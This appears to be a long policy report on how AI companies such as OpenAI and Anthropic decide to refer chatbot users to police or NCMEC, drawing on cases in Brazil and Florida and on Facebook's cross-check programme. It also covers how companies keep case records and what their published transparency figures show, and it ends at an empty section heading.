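When Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a threat to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whoever made the decision was judging a threat against their own boss. That person might have been quicker to report it than a threat against a stranger, or hesitated for fear of seeming to use the police on the company's behalf. Anthropic could address this conflict of interest by keeping the target of a threat out of the decision and asking an outside expert to review the case, but whether it has such a rule is not public.

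A company could disclose the job title of whoever makes the final decision, which would be enough for outsiders to know whether that person is a lawyer, an investigator or a lobbyist. It does not have to name individual employees, who could face harassment.

### What happened at Facebook

Social media companies have had this argument for longer, mostly about removing posts. The best-documented example is cross-check, a programme at Facebook's owner, Meta, that gave extra review to posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners before the company enforced its rules against them. Jeff Horwitz (2021) revealed in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In one case from 2019, a football star posted nude pictures of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook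 took them down.

Facebook said it had designed the programme to prevent mistakes, and conceded that some of the criticism was fair. It then asked for an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions.

The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion on Meta's Cross-Check Program* (2022) accepted that a company making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day needs some way to catch errors. But it found that cross-check seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, which Meta claimed was its purpose. Under cross-check, Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts from users on its lists, and left the posts up in the meantime. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide severe violations during the review and separate its business partners from users whose speech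 matters for human rights. In 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part, but refused to label the accounts of the politicians and business partners on the lists.

Meta's cross-check program added reviewers who could stop the company from wrongly removing a post, but it gave no comparable protection to people the post might hurt. An AI company makes the same mistake if an employee needs three approvals to call the police but none to close the case. Each extra approval then reduces false alarms but increases missed threats, even if everyone is careful and well-meaning.

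The clearest evidence about public affairs staff comes from India. The Journal's *Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics* (Purnell and Horwitz, 2020) reported that employees who policed the platform had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a ruling-party politician, should lose his account over his posts about Muslims. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed this and told staff that punishing the party's politicians would hurt the company's business there. A spokesman acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about political fallout but said her opposition was not the only factor. Facebook banned Singh a few weeks after the article appeared.

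The timing suggests that the original recommendation was sound, or at least that Facebook could not defend ignoring it. This is only one case, but a Facebook data scientist described a broader pattern in an internal presentation from December 2020, which became public in 2021 with the Facebook Papers. The data scientist wrote that the company routinely made exceptions for powerful people, and that the public policy team regularly blocked changes that could harm them.

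In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the Oversight Board recommended that specialists handle influential users' political posts and be "insulated from political and economic interference". Meta has not separated content decisions very far from government relations. In January 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company was relaxing several of its content rules.

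Such staff may be worth consulting even if they have no vote, because they often know a country's politics and police better than an investigator in California does. They can warn that a referral in that country might lead to torture, or that the supposed threat is a line from a popular song.

The Facebook examples also involve famous people, whereas most users flagged for violent chats are unknown to any government. A public affairs team has little reason to protect one of these users. It has more reason to worry about the total number of referrals, because headlines about a chatbot that informs on its users could drive customers away. If public relations does influence AI companies' referrals, it is more likely to affect the threshold for referral than the decision in a particular case, so looking for vetoes of individual referrals may miss its influence.

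### Four ways to assign the decision

The number of people who must agree to a referral strongly affects which cases are referred. In an invented example, investigators escalate 100 dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones. Each reviewer independently supports referring 90% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones.

| Rule for making a referral | Dangerous cases referred | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases referred |
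|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| Two people must both agree | 81 | 19 | 90 |
| Three people must all agree | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| Two out of three must agree | 97 | 3 | 216 |
| Any one of three can refer | Almost 100 | Almost none | 657 |

A majority vote of three people makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one person does, but only if the three form separate opinions. They won't if they all read the same one-page summary or wait for the boss to speak. A manager's veto over an investigator works like the second row. Compared with letting the investigator decide alone, it prevents reports on 210 harmless users but misses nine additional dangerous ones.

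**A single accountable officer** can decide quickly, and it is clear who is responsible. Banks offer a precedent, since US law requires them to report suspicious transactions and many leave the decision to a compliance officer. In 2014 the US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million, partly because the company had failed to file such reports. He settled for $250,000 in 2017. An officer who can be fined for missing a case but not for a false alarm has reason to report almost anything, and US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Without any personal risk, though, the officer may just follow the chief executive's preferences.

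If a committee makes the final decision, its members can correct one another's blind spots, but each can also assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Before a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, the university had a Care Team of administrators, including lawyers, for students in difficulty. Several departments knew of alarming incidents involving him. The Virginia Tech Review Panel's *Mass Shootings at Virginia Tech* (2007) concluded that "no one knew all the information and no one connected all the dots". It also found that officials wrongly believed privacy law stopped them from sharing what they knew.

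An AI company's committee would probably have the conversation in front of it, so delay and deadlock are likelier problems than assembling the facts. The *BSA/AML Examination Manual*, the guidance for US bank examiners, says that a bank that uses a committee should have a clear process for resolving disagreements about whether to file a suspicious activity report. An AI company would also need a rule for cases that arise outside working hours.

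**Investigators could refer cases on their own authority.** California gives teachers, doctors and many other professionals this independence when they suspect child abuse. Their duty to report is individual, and the state's penal code forbids supervisors to impede it. This independence could lead to too many reports. US child protection agencies received about 4.3 million referrals in 2022 and screened out roughly half of them without an investigation.

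The design also puts a heavy burden on junior staff. *"I Have Blood on My Hands"* (Craig Silverman, Ryan Mac and Pranav Dixit, BuzzFeed News, 2020) quotes parts of a memo by Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist who hunted for fake political accounts. Zhang wrote that she had made decisions affecting national presidents without oversight, and that she felt responsible for the harm in countries she had no time to investigate. Facebook replied that it had specialised teams for this work and investigated each issue carefully. Investigators with this authority would need a second reviewer, if only to share the responsibility.

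**Written reasons for overruling an investigator.** Managers make the final decision, but they have to sign an explanation if they overrule an investigator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something similar in 2016, when Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, approved the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen against her reviewers' advice. A senior reviewer, Ellis Unger, appealed, and the commissioner let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency then published the memos, so outsiders could see who had disagreed and why.

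An AI company might find it harder to get honest memos. Plaintiffs can demand them, so lawyers would have a reason to keep them short and bland. A manager could also avoid having to overrule an investigator in writing by making clear in advance which recommendations would be unwelcome. To prevent that, the company would have to record the investigator's view before the manager gave theirs.

The third and fourth designs work well together. Two investigators who agree that a case meets the threshold could refer it themselves, and an executive who wanted to stop them would have to give written reasons within a few hours. Otherwise, the referral would go ahead. Lawyers could still object, but nobody could block a referral just by delaying. At OpenAI, the reasons would have to go to someone other than Kwon, such as a committee of directors, because he manages the two departments most likely to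 disagree.

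## What leaves the company and what recipients do with it

A company that decides to report a user must also choose what to send and to whom. Recipients often know nothing about the user except what the company tells them.

| Channel | What the company sends | Who receives it | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline report | Files, account details, sometimes details of the child | NCMEC, then police | May notice a ban, but usually not the report |
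| Referral | Anything from a short description to the messages | The FBI or another police force | Often nothing until police arrive |
| Answer to an emergency request | Data the police asked for, if the company agrees | The force that asked | Usually nothing at the time |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | A short alert without the conversation | A person already linked to the account | That the link exists |
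| Signal to another company | Usernames, email addresses, hashes or keywords | Other companies in the scheme | Usually nothing |

### The Brazilian case

On 19 June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. According to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site G1, OpenAI had noticed worrying conversations and told the FBI. The FBI passed the information to a cyber operations laboratory in Brazil's justice ministry. The state's civil police then identified the man and asked a court for search and arrest warrants.

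Police believe he wanted to avoid paying child support. In his messages, he claimed that he had offered a gunman 50,000 reais and that the gunman refused after learning the target was a child. He asked about poisons and their effects on the body. He also wrote that he had thought about killing two police officers that week, and asked where his urge to kill people came from. Investigators say he had planned the murder for 20 June, the day after his arrest.

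The farmer admitted writing the messages but denied that he meant to act on them. Rijo, relaying a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report, writes that the farmer spent 54 days in custody. He was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His release did not settle whether he is guilty.

If the investigators are right about the date, the information passed through two countries with one day to spare. How well the handover worked is harder to judge, because the conversations had gone on for two months and the date of OpenAI's report is not public. OpenAI may have noticed the danger late and the agencies moved quickly, in which case detection needs to improve. Or OpenAI may have reported him early and an agency was slow to pass the information on, in which case reports need a faster route to the local police.

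His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. So far only the defence has made this claim in public. If it is true, the omission is serious. A man who asks why he wants to kill people may be looking for help, and the next few exchanges would show whether he took any. The replies would also show whether he brought up poison himself or the chatbot led him to it. OpenAI might have left them out to limit what it disclosed, but it also has an interest in withholding a record of how its product behaved.

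US law may explain why OpenAI went through the FBI. The Stored Communications Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local agency, so its emergency exception does not clearly allow a company to send conversations directly to a foreign police force. The FBI also has contacts abroad that an AI company lacks. But each extra agency adds delay and may pass on a shorter version of what it received.

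The justice ministry's laboratory told the state police that this was the third case of its kind in Brazil. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its referrals by country, so it is unclear how many other referrals took a similar route.

### Anthropic's two referrals

Anthropic reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026, and the police seem to have seen more of the conversation in one case than in the other. In August, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user intended to kill its employees. According to a local newspaper cited by Boguslaw in the American Prospect magazine, the company then refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy.

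The officers therefore had to judge the threat from a summary written by the company that the user had threatened, and a joke and a plan can look identical in a summary. The officers could have applied for a warrant, but much of their evidence would have been the same summary. Anthropic's published policies allow it to disclose user data in an emergency, so it could probably have shared the messages if it thought the danger was immediate. It may have wanted a judge to decide whether the police should read a private conversation. That position is defensible, but it gives the user little privacy once the company has accused him of planning a murder.

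In the Florida case, the police clearly learned what the messages contained. According to the arrest report, as described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the woman told Claude at 5:10 on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and a little after 1 a.m. the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. The public accounts don't show whether Anthropic volunteered the text or the police obtained it later.

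The referral was fairly quick. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the technology site Tom's Hardware, which found a felony charge dated Wednesday, 30 September, in court records. If she wrote the messages the previous weekend, the flag, review, referral and charge all fell within about four days. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and an intelligence detective from the sheriff's office, which she had allegedly threatened, took over the case.

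Her explanation that she used Claude as a diary may matter legally, because the Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. According to Wilkins, she apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. Prosecutors could argue that the company's review process made the messages viewable, and her lawyers could answer that she never meant anyone to see them. If a court accepted the prosecutors' argument, it would be much easier to charge people over what they type to a chatbot.

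Boguslaw also describes a separate security operation at Anthropic that protects its staff and executives. The company told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and that it was already tracking several of the people it later reported to police. Boguslaw calls this pre-crime policing and links it to the monitoring of activists. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. His article does not show that the security staff search Claude conversations, but the two operations have an obvious reason to share information when a user threatens the company. Anthropic has not explained what rules govern any such sharing.

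### When the police ask first

In an emergency request, the police already have a person in mind and want data that could help find or stop them, such as an address, recent logins or messages. The procedure is meant to be fast, so the company has little time to check that the request is genuine.

Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged emergency requests. The FBI warned companies in November 2024 that such fraud was continuing. A chatbot company deceived in this way could give a stalker or blackmailer a user's conversations as well as their address. The usual protection is to call the police force back on a number the company already has, which takes a few minutes.

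Anthropic has had little experience with emergency requests. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists none, according to the Tom's Hardware article.

### Reports of child abuse

CyberTipline reports follow a more established process. OpenAI says in its child safety figures for the first half of 2025 that a report may include the illegal material and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police. OpenAI sends supplemental reports when it has more information about the worst cases, such as the ongoing abuse of a child.

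OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, so the number of reports is not the number of suspects. In that half-year it filed 75,027 reports containing 74,559 pieces of content, so at least 468 reports had no file attached. Some of those may have been supplementary reports or reports about text.

For the Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. They estimated that between 5% and 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. Officers had too many reports to investigate and could not tell which to open first. Two reports might each contain a similar image and little else, but one might lead to a man who was abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared the image once.

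Reports that do not lead to an arrest can still be true. Some concern people abroad, some lack enough information to identify anyone, and some describe real crimes that nobody has time to pursue. But the researchers also found that platforms left important fields blank in many reports, and that officers spent time on viral images people shared as a joke or out of outrage.

To find a person and judge the urgency, investigators need an IP address with the time of the upload, a working email address or phone number, and the messages around the image. They also need to know whether a person at the company looked at the file. US courts disagree about whether police can open a file without a warrant if only software matched it, so many officers get one to be safe. A company can save them days by having a reviewer look at the file and record that on the report form.

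Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, did not describe a crime under German law. Some of these reports were accurate but fell outside German law because it differs from US law. Officers still had to assess every report.

AI companies have added a new kind of report that contains little detail. NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon's checks of its training data. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline division, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because the company did not disclose where the images came from. Other companies' AI-related reports contained information police could use. Amazon may still have met its legal duty, because the law lets providers decide how much detail to include.

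Chatbot companies can also send the police too much material. A suspect's chat history can run to thousands of pages, while an image takes seconds to look at. In November 2026 OpenAI offered child-safety police units a tool that reads long chat logs, suggests connections and builds timelines, with links to the source text, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The links matter because a summary can leave out the sentence that makes a remark innocent. Defence lawyers will want the full log, since OpenAI could make the accusation, supply the evidence and provide the software that interprets it.

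### Parents and chosen contacts

Parents know where the teenager is and can walk into the room, so they can often act sooner than the police, and they don't carry guns. If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI alerts them by email, text message, push notification or all three. Human review of distress cases reduces false alarms but slows the alert. When the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested the system in 2025 by writing about self-harm from a teenager's account, the alert took about a day to arrive, which is too slow for someone in immediate danger. But one test is little evidence of the usual speed.

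Leaving the conversation out of the alert limits the damage if the software is wrong, and it protects a teenager who has written about sexuality or about their parents. But a parent who learns only that something may be wrong has to raise a difficult subject without knowing what the problem is. In some families, the parent is the cause of the distress. A teenager who fears the alert can also use an account that isn't linked to a parent's.

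In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that will let adults choose their own contact. This gives users some control over who hears about a crisis, which neither a police referral nor a parental alert does. However, it covers only people who expected to need help and had somebody to name. OpenAI described the contact as someone to alert when the user "may need additional support", so the feature fits suicidal users much better than users who are planning to hurt someone else. A friend who receives a vague alert about a possible attacker might not know whether to call the police, and could be a target.

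### Sharing between companies

A person who loses an account for abusing children can open another on a different service. Lantern, which the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets member companies warn each other by uploading signals, such as usernames, email addresses, image hashes or keywords that abusers use. Other members check these signals against their own services, investigate any match and decide for themselves whether to act. The Tech Coalition describes signals as clues, not proof.

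Members added about 296,000 signals in 2024 and used Lantern's signals to act against more than 100,000 accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's report for that year. Those figures don't measure how many of the accounts belonged to abusers, or how many the companies would have caught without the programme. OpenAI had joined by November 2026, according to Newsroom America, so there is no public evidence yet of what a chatbot company's signals add.

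If one company wrongly labels a person's email address and shares the label, several others may open investigations into that person, who may never learn why. The main protection is independent review at each company, which weakens if busy reviewers assume the first company had a good reason for the label.

Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, so OpenAI could not have used it to warn Roblox, one of its first members, about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent chats, even if OpenAI had already joined. For other kinds of misuse, companies share information less formally. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers hacking, fraud and influence operations among other things, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It is easier to agree on what counts as an abuse image than on what counts as a dangerous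 remark, so a similar program for violent threats would probably pass on many more mistakes.

### After the handover

A good warning can fail if it doesn't reach the right office. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida had guns and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office, and the next month the man killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. Months earlier, another person had reported a YouTube comment posted under his name about becoming a school shooter, but the FBI had failed to identify the author.

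An AI company can usually help identify a user because it holds account details that an ordinary caller doesn't have. Those details may still be misleading if the user signed up with a throwaway email address or connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from another city or country. When OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would find users' precise locations. The article also raised the risk of swatting, in which someone makes a threat in another person's name so that armed police go to the victim's home. Swatters could easily exploit a chatbot company that reports threats automatically or in haste.

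Companies can work out in advance where to send a warning. British Columbia officials say OpenAI asked them for help reaching the RCMP after the Tumbler Ridge attack, which suggests that it had no ready contact there. If its managers had decided to make a referral in June 2025, staff might have lost time looking for the right officer. OpenAI has since promised to establish a contact.

After a referral, the company may never learn whether it was right. Police have good reasons to keep investigations confidential, and US law does not require them to tell the company what they found. OpenAI cited only two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer, as evidence that its referrals disrupt plots. If that is all it has, its staff are adjusting their threshold based mainly on cases that reached the press, which are more likely to be dramatic than typical. Police could help without revealing anything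 sensitive by telling the company whether officers found the person and whether they considered the danger real.

The lack of feedback also hurts people whom companies wrongly report. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police examined his data from Google and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report.

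That father at least had a document that cleared him. When an AI company reports someone for a violent chat, that person may not know about the referral and so may be unable to contest it. OpenAI lets users appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but its April 2026 description of the process does not mention appeals against referrals. A successful appeal might restore the account but leave the accusation in a police file. The company could send the police a correction whenever it reverses a ban in a case it referred. This would take little work, but if the referral crossed a border, the correction would have to follow the same route through every agency that holds a copy.

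## How decisions are recorded and what companies publish

A company can correct a mistaken referral, or learn from a threat it missed, only if it recorded what it decided and why. These records are confidential, so outsiders depend on retention policies, lawsuits and published totals to learn about the decisions.

### What a usable case file holds

Someone who reopens a case a year later needs eight things to reconstruct the decision.

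| Entry | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|
| The flag, with the software's score or the name of the person who raised it | What drew attention to the case, and how strongly |
| The text the reviewer read | Whether the reviewer saw one message or the whole conversation |
| The criteria in force that day | Whether staff applied the right version of the rules |
| Each person's recommendation | Whether anybody disagreed |
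| The decision | Whether the company closed the case, banned the user or made a referral |
| Who made it | Who has to answer for it |
| The reasons | Which facts mattered |
| The time of each step | Where any delay arose |

Recording which version of the criteria was used matters at OpenAI because the company has loosened them, so a decision that looks wrong under the new criteria may have been correct under the old ones. Recording the time of each step would help explain why Anthropic took more than three days to tell San Francisco police about a threat to its chief executive. An auditor could see whether the case spent the weekend in a queue or waiting for a manager's decision.

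Reviewers are probably most likely to skip recording their reasons when they decide to take no action. A referral produces some paperwork anyway, because somebody has to write to the police, but a reviewer may be able to close a case with a click. US bank examiners have met the same problem with suspicious transactions, and their *BSA/AML Examination Manual* encourages banks to document decisions not to file a report as well as decisions to file one.

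### What companies keep

The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership is an industry group whose founding members include Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Its *Best Practices Framework* (2021) asks companies to log complaints, decisions and enforcement actions, in line with their own data policies. A company could meet that standard without recording the reasons for its decisions.

Anthropic says it keeps conversations for up to two years if its software flags them as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the software's scores for up to seven years. If it uses the full periods, an auditor in the third year could see that the software had rated a conversation as dangerous but could no longer read the conversation. A user whose violent short story was wrongly flagged might also object, because Anthropic could keep the score for five years after deleting the story.

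Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its Mythos-class models and future models with similar capabilities. The arrangement still covers its other models, so a reviewer looking for one of those conversations may find no record of it.

US law requires a provider that reports child abuse material to the CyberTipline to preserve the report's contents for at least a year. The minimum was 90 days until Congress changed the law in 2024. The duty begins with the report, so it does not cover cases that a company reviewed and decided not to report.

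OpenAI's investigators rate risk against structured criteria, which suggests that they keep some written record. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will presumably ask for those ratings if their lawsuits proceed.

### Why the files may be thin

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, and the company completed about 98% of them at least in part. Most of the people who asked had nothing to do with violence, and deletion protects them if hackers or curious employees get into the data. But deletion can also remove older conversations that would have helped a reviewer see a pattern.

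This conflict became public in a copyright case in May 2025, when US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence. OpenAI, which normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, called the order an intrusion on its users' privacy. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. The order concerned ChatGPT's output, and a company can preserve whole conversations without recording how its reviewers assessed them.

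Privacy law also discourages companies from keeping detailed records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and generally lets people request a copy of what a company holds on them. A note that a named person may be planning a murder is extremely sensitive, particularly if it is wrong. The regulation has exceptions, including for legal claims, so it restricts such records but doesn't forbid them. A company could also remove the user's identity after a time and keep the reasoning behind its decision, although a detailed account of someone's threats may still identify them.

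Attorney-client privilege can also make a company's decision harder to check. Under US law, a company can withhold from a court confidential communications in which its staff seek legal advice. If an investigator asks a company lawyer whether the Stored Communications Act allows a referral, the exchange is probably privileged. The privilege does not cover the facts of the case or an ordinary assessment of how dangerous someone seems. But when investigators want to call the police and lawyers object, the explanation for the final decision may be mostly in the privileged messages.

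Staff may also avoid writing things down because they fear discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. A message like "I think he will do it" would badly damage the company's defense before a jury if the company had then closed the case. Regulators can demand documents too. PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a broad subpoena on subjects including data handling and effects on minors.

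Google shows how far a large company may go to avoid leaving records. For years it automatically deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default, and it taught employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail, though he imposed no sanctions for them. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they have much less power over a phone conversation that nobody wrote up.

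Keeping few records also carries a legal risk, however. Both the Stored Communications Act and OpenAI's policy on government requests make emergency disclosure depend on the company's good-faith belief that somebody is in danger. A note written at the time of the decision is the best evidence of what the company believed. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, objects that good-faith belief is a standard "the company applies to itself". That is true when the company makes the decision, but a judge can examine the belief later, to the extent that the records allow.

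### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI counts two kinds of contact with the authorities: reports of suspected child exploitation and requests it receives from governments. The 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the earlier figures come from its reports on child safety and government requests.

| What OpenAI counts | January to June 2026 | Earlier half-year |
|---|---|---|
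| CyberTipline reports | 126,597 | 75,027 (January to June 2025) |
| Non-content requests, such as a subpoena for a name or payment details | 620 | 224 (July to December 2025) |
| Content requests, such as a search warrant for conversations | 146 | 75 (July to December 2025) |
| Emergency requests | 28 | 10 (July to December 2025) |

Police requests to OpenAI for user data have grown quickly. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 57 non-content requests, 13 content requests and one emergency request. By early 2026, non-content and content requests had each grown about elevenfold. These totals exclude US national security demands, which companies may publish only in wide ranges. OpenAI gave a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

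The same reports also include how often OpenAI handed over data. In the second half of 2025, it did so for 62 of the 75 content requests (83%) and 146 of the 224 non-content requests (65%), but for only one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI does not explain why it provided no data for the other nine. Some may have been fraudulent, concerned people without accounts, or not involved a real emergency. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the company does not automatically hand over data when police call a request urgent.

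The CyberTipline figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A year later, it sent 79 times as many reports, but they covered only 23 times as many pieces of content. The average fell from more than three pieces per report to about one, so part of the increase in reports may come from how OpenAI groups content into reports. More users, new ways to upload images and better detection could explain much of the rest.

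Changes in the law also affect these counts. NCMEC recorded a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking after Congress made those reports mandatory in 2024. Companies may have found more trafficking, but they also had a new legal duty to report it.

None of the four totals counts OpenAI's own referrals to the police over threats of violence.

### From 15 to 30 a year to over 200 a quarter

Two figures for those referrals have become public. In *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, Wells cites unnamed sources who put the 2025 rate at 15 to 30 a year, or about four to eight a quarter. OpenAI's own count for July to September 2026 is "over 200".

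OpenAI's referrals have almost certainly risen, because only an enormous change of definition could otherwise explain the gap between its two figures. The company has also loosened its criteria and faced dozens of lawsuits over a case it did not refer. The size of the increase is much less certain, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two figures measure the same thing.

The lower figure may cover only threats of violence. OpenAI described the higher figure as "law enforcement referrals" without defining the phrase. According to Rijo, one of the two news reports OpenAI linked as examples concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, so the higher figure may include more than planned attacks. It is also unclear what counts as one referral. If OpenAI tells both the FBI and a local police force about one user and later sends each an update, it could count one referral or four.

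Old cases may also have temporarily raised the total for the third quarter of 2026. Canada's AI minister said Altman had agreed to have OpenAI re-examine them, and any that it reported to the police that quarter would have added to the total. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing quarterly figures from the start of 2025 under a single definition.

The higher figure also changes the relative importance of OpenAI's other statistics. In early 2026, police were making about 14 emergency requests a quarter (28 in six months). Later that year, OpenAI was making unprompted referrals at more than 14 times that rate. It has published only one rounded number for the referrals, whereas for the 2025 emergency requests it has published the number received, the number granted and the number of accounts affected.

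### The Community Safety Report

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report every six months. It plans to release the first one, about July to December 2026, early the following year. Bot Mutiny writes that the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to community safety problems, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data".

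OpenAI has not specified which data it considers relevant. Rijo notes that the company did not commit to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts, the number of chats that ChatGPT ended automatically, or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages. It also did not promise to publish the outcomes of its referrals. OpenAI committed to sharing "meaningful findings" and will itself decide which findings are meaningful.

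The anonymised examples could be more useful than the totals, because they let a reader judge the reasoning in a case. That depends on who chooses them, since a company that picks its own will be tempted to show plots it disrupted and leave out users it reported by mistake, such as a novelist. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, sets a modest precedent in its report *Government Information Requests*, which describes some recent requests, including one in which it did not provide the information. OpenAI could do the same with difficult cases that it closed, if it removed enough detail to protect the users.

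OpenAI has already shown that it can publish more exact measures. When it released its classifier for child abuse images in November 2026, it also issued a technical document with sections on precision and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, a company that tested the tool, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The equivalent for violence would be the share of flagged conversations in which a reviewer found a credible threat. That figure would be less certain, because reviewers are more likely to agree about an image than about whether a written threat is serious.

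### Other AI companies

Anthropic publishes the most about its own mistakes. It reports the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects companies' disclosures, lists the figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | Anthropic |
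| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | Anthropic |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | No AI Lockout |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | Anthropic |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but appeals became three times as likely to succeed. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic banned many more people by mistake, though it may also have become more willing to grant appeals.

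The bans may also cover more kinds of violations than before. In 2025 Anthropic described them as enforcement of its usage policy, but by July 2026 it also cited its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. If millions of the new bans were for logging in from an unsupported country, the success rate of appeals would be a very poor measure of how well the company judges threats.

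Anthropic's child safety figures used to count pieces of content and now count reports. It reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, but for the first half of 2026 it lists 15,079 reports. The new format has the advantage of separating reports by how the case arose. Matches with known images produced 12,614 reports, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These 193 are the most similar to reviewers' decisions about violence, because they cannot be settled by matching images. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic's page does not explain the gap.

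Governments request data from Anthropic much less often than from OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two requests for content, 20 for other data and no emergency requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while police obtained legal process. Its published categories don't include referrals the company makes itself. Anthropic's next half-yearly figures will cover the months in which it reported users to police in San Francisco and Florida, but they will not show either referral unless the company adds a category.

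Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC but does not separate those related to AI, according to Ars Technica. A rise in abuse on Gemini could therefore go unnoticed among the much larger number of reports from Google's other services.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. These reports cover only activity in the EU, and Anthropic's covers only certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is mostly about blocking links to illegal or prohibited material and taking action against accounts.

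OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* is most useful for its counting rules. OpenAI counts removing a post and closing the account behind it as two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total overstates how many people lost access. The company acknowledges that it closes some reports from users and outside organisations without action when it finds that the content broke neither the law nor its terms. This is a rare official mention of closed cases, but it concerns complaints about content, not conversations that software flagged as dangerous.

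### Social media reports

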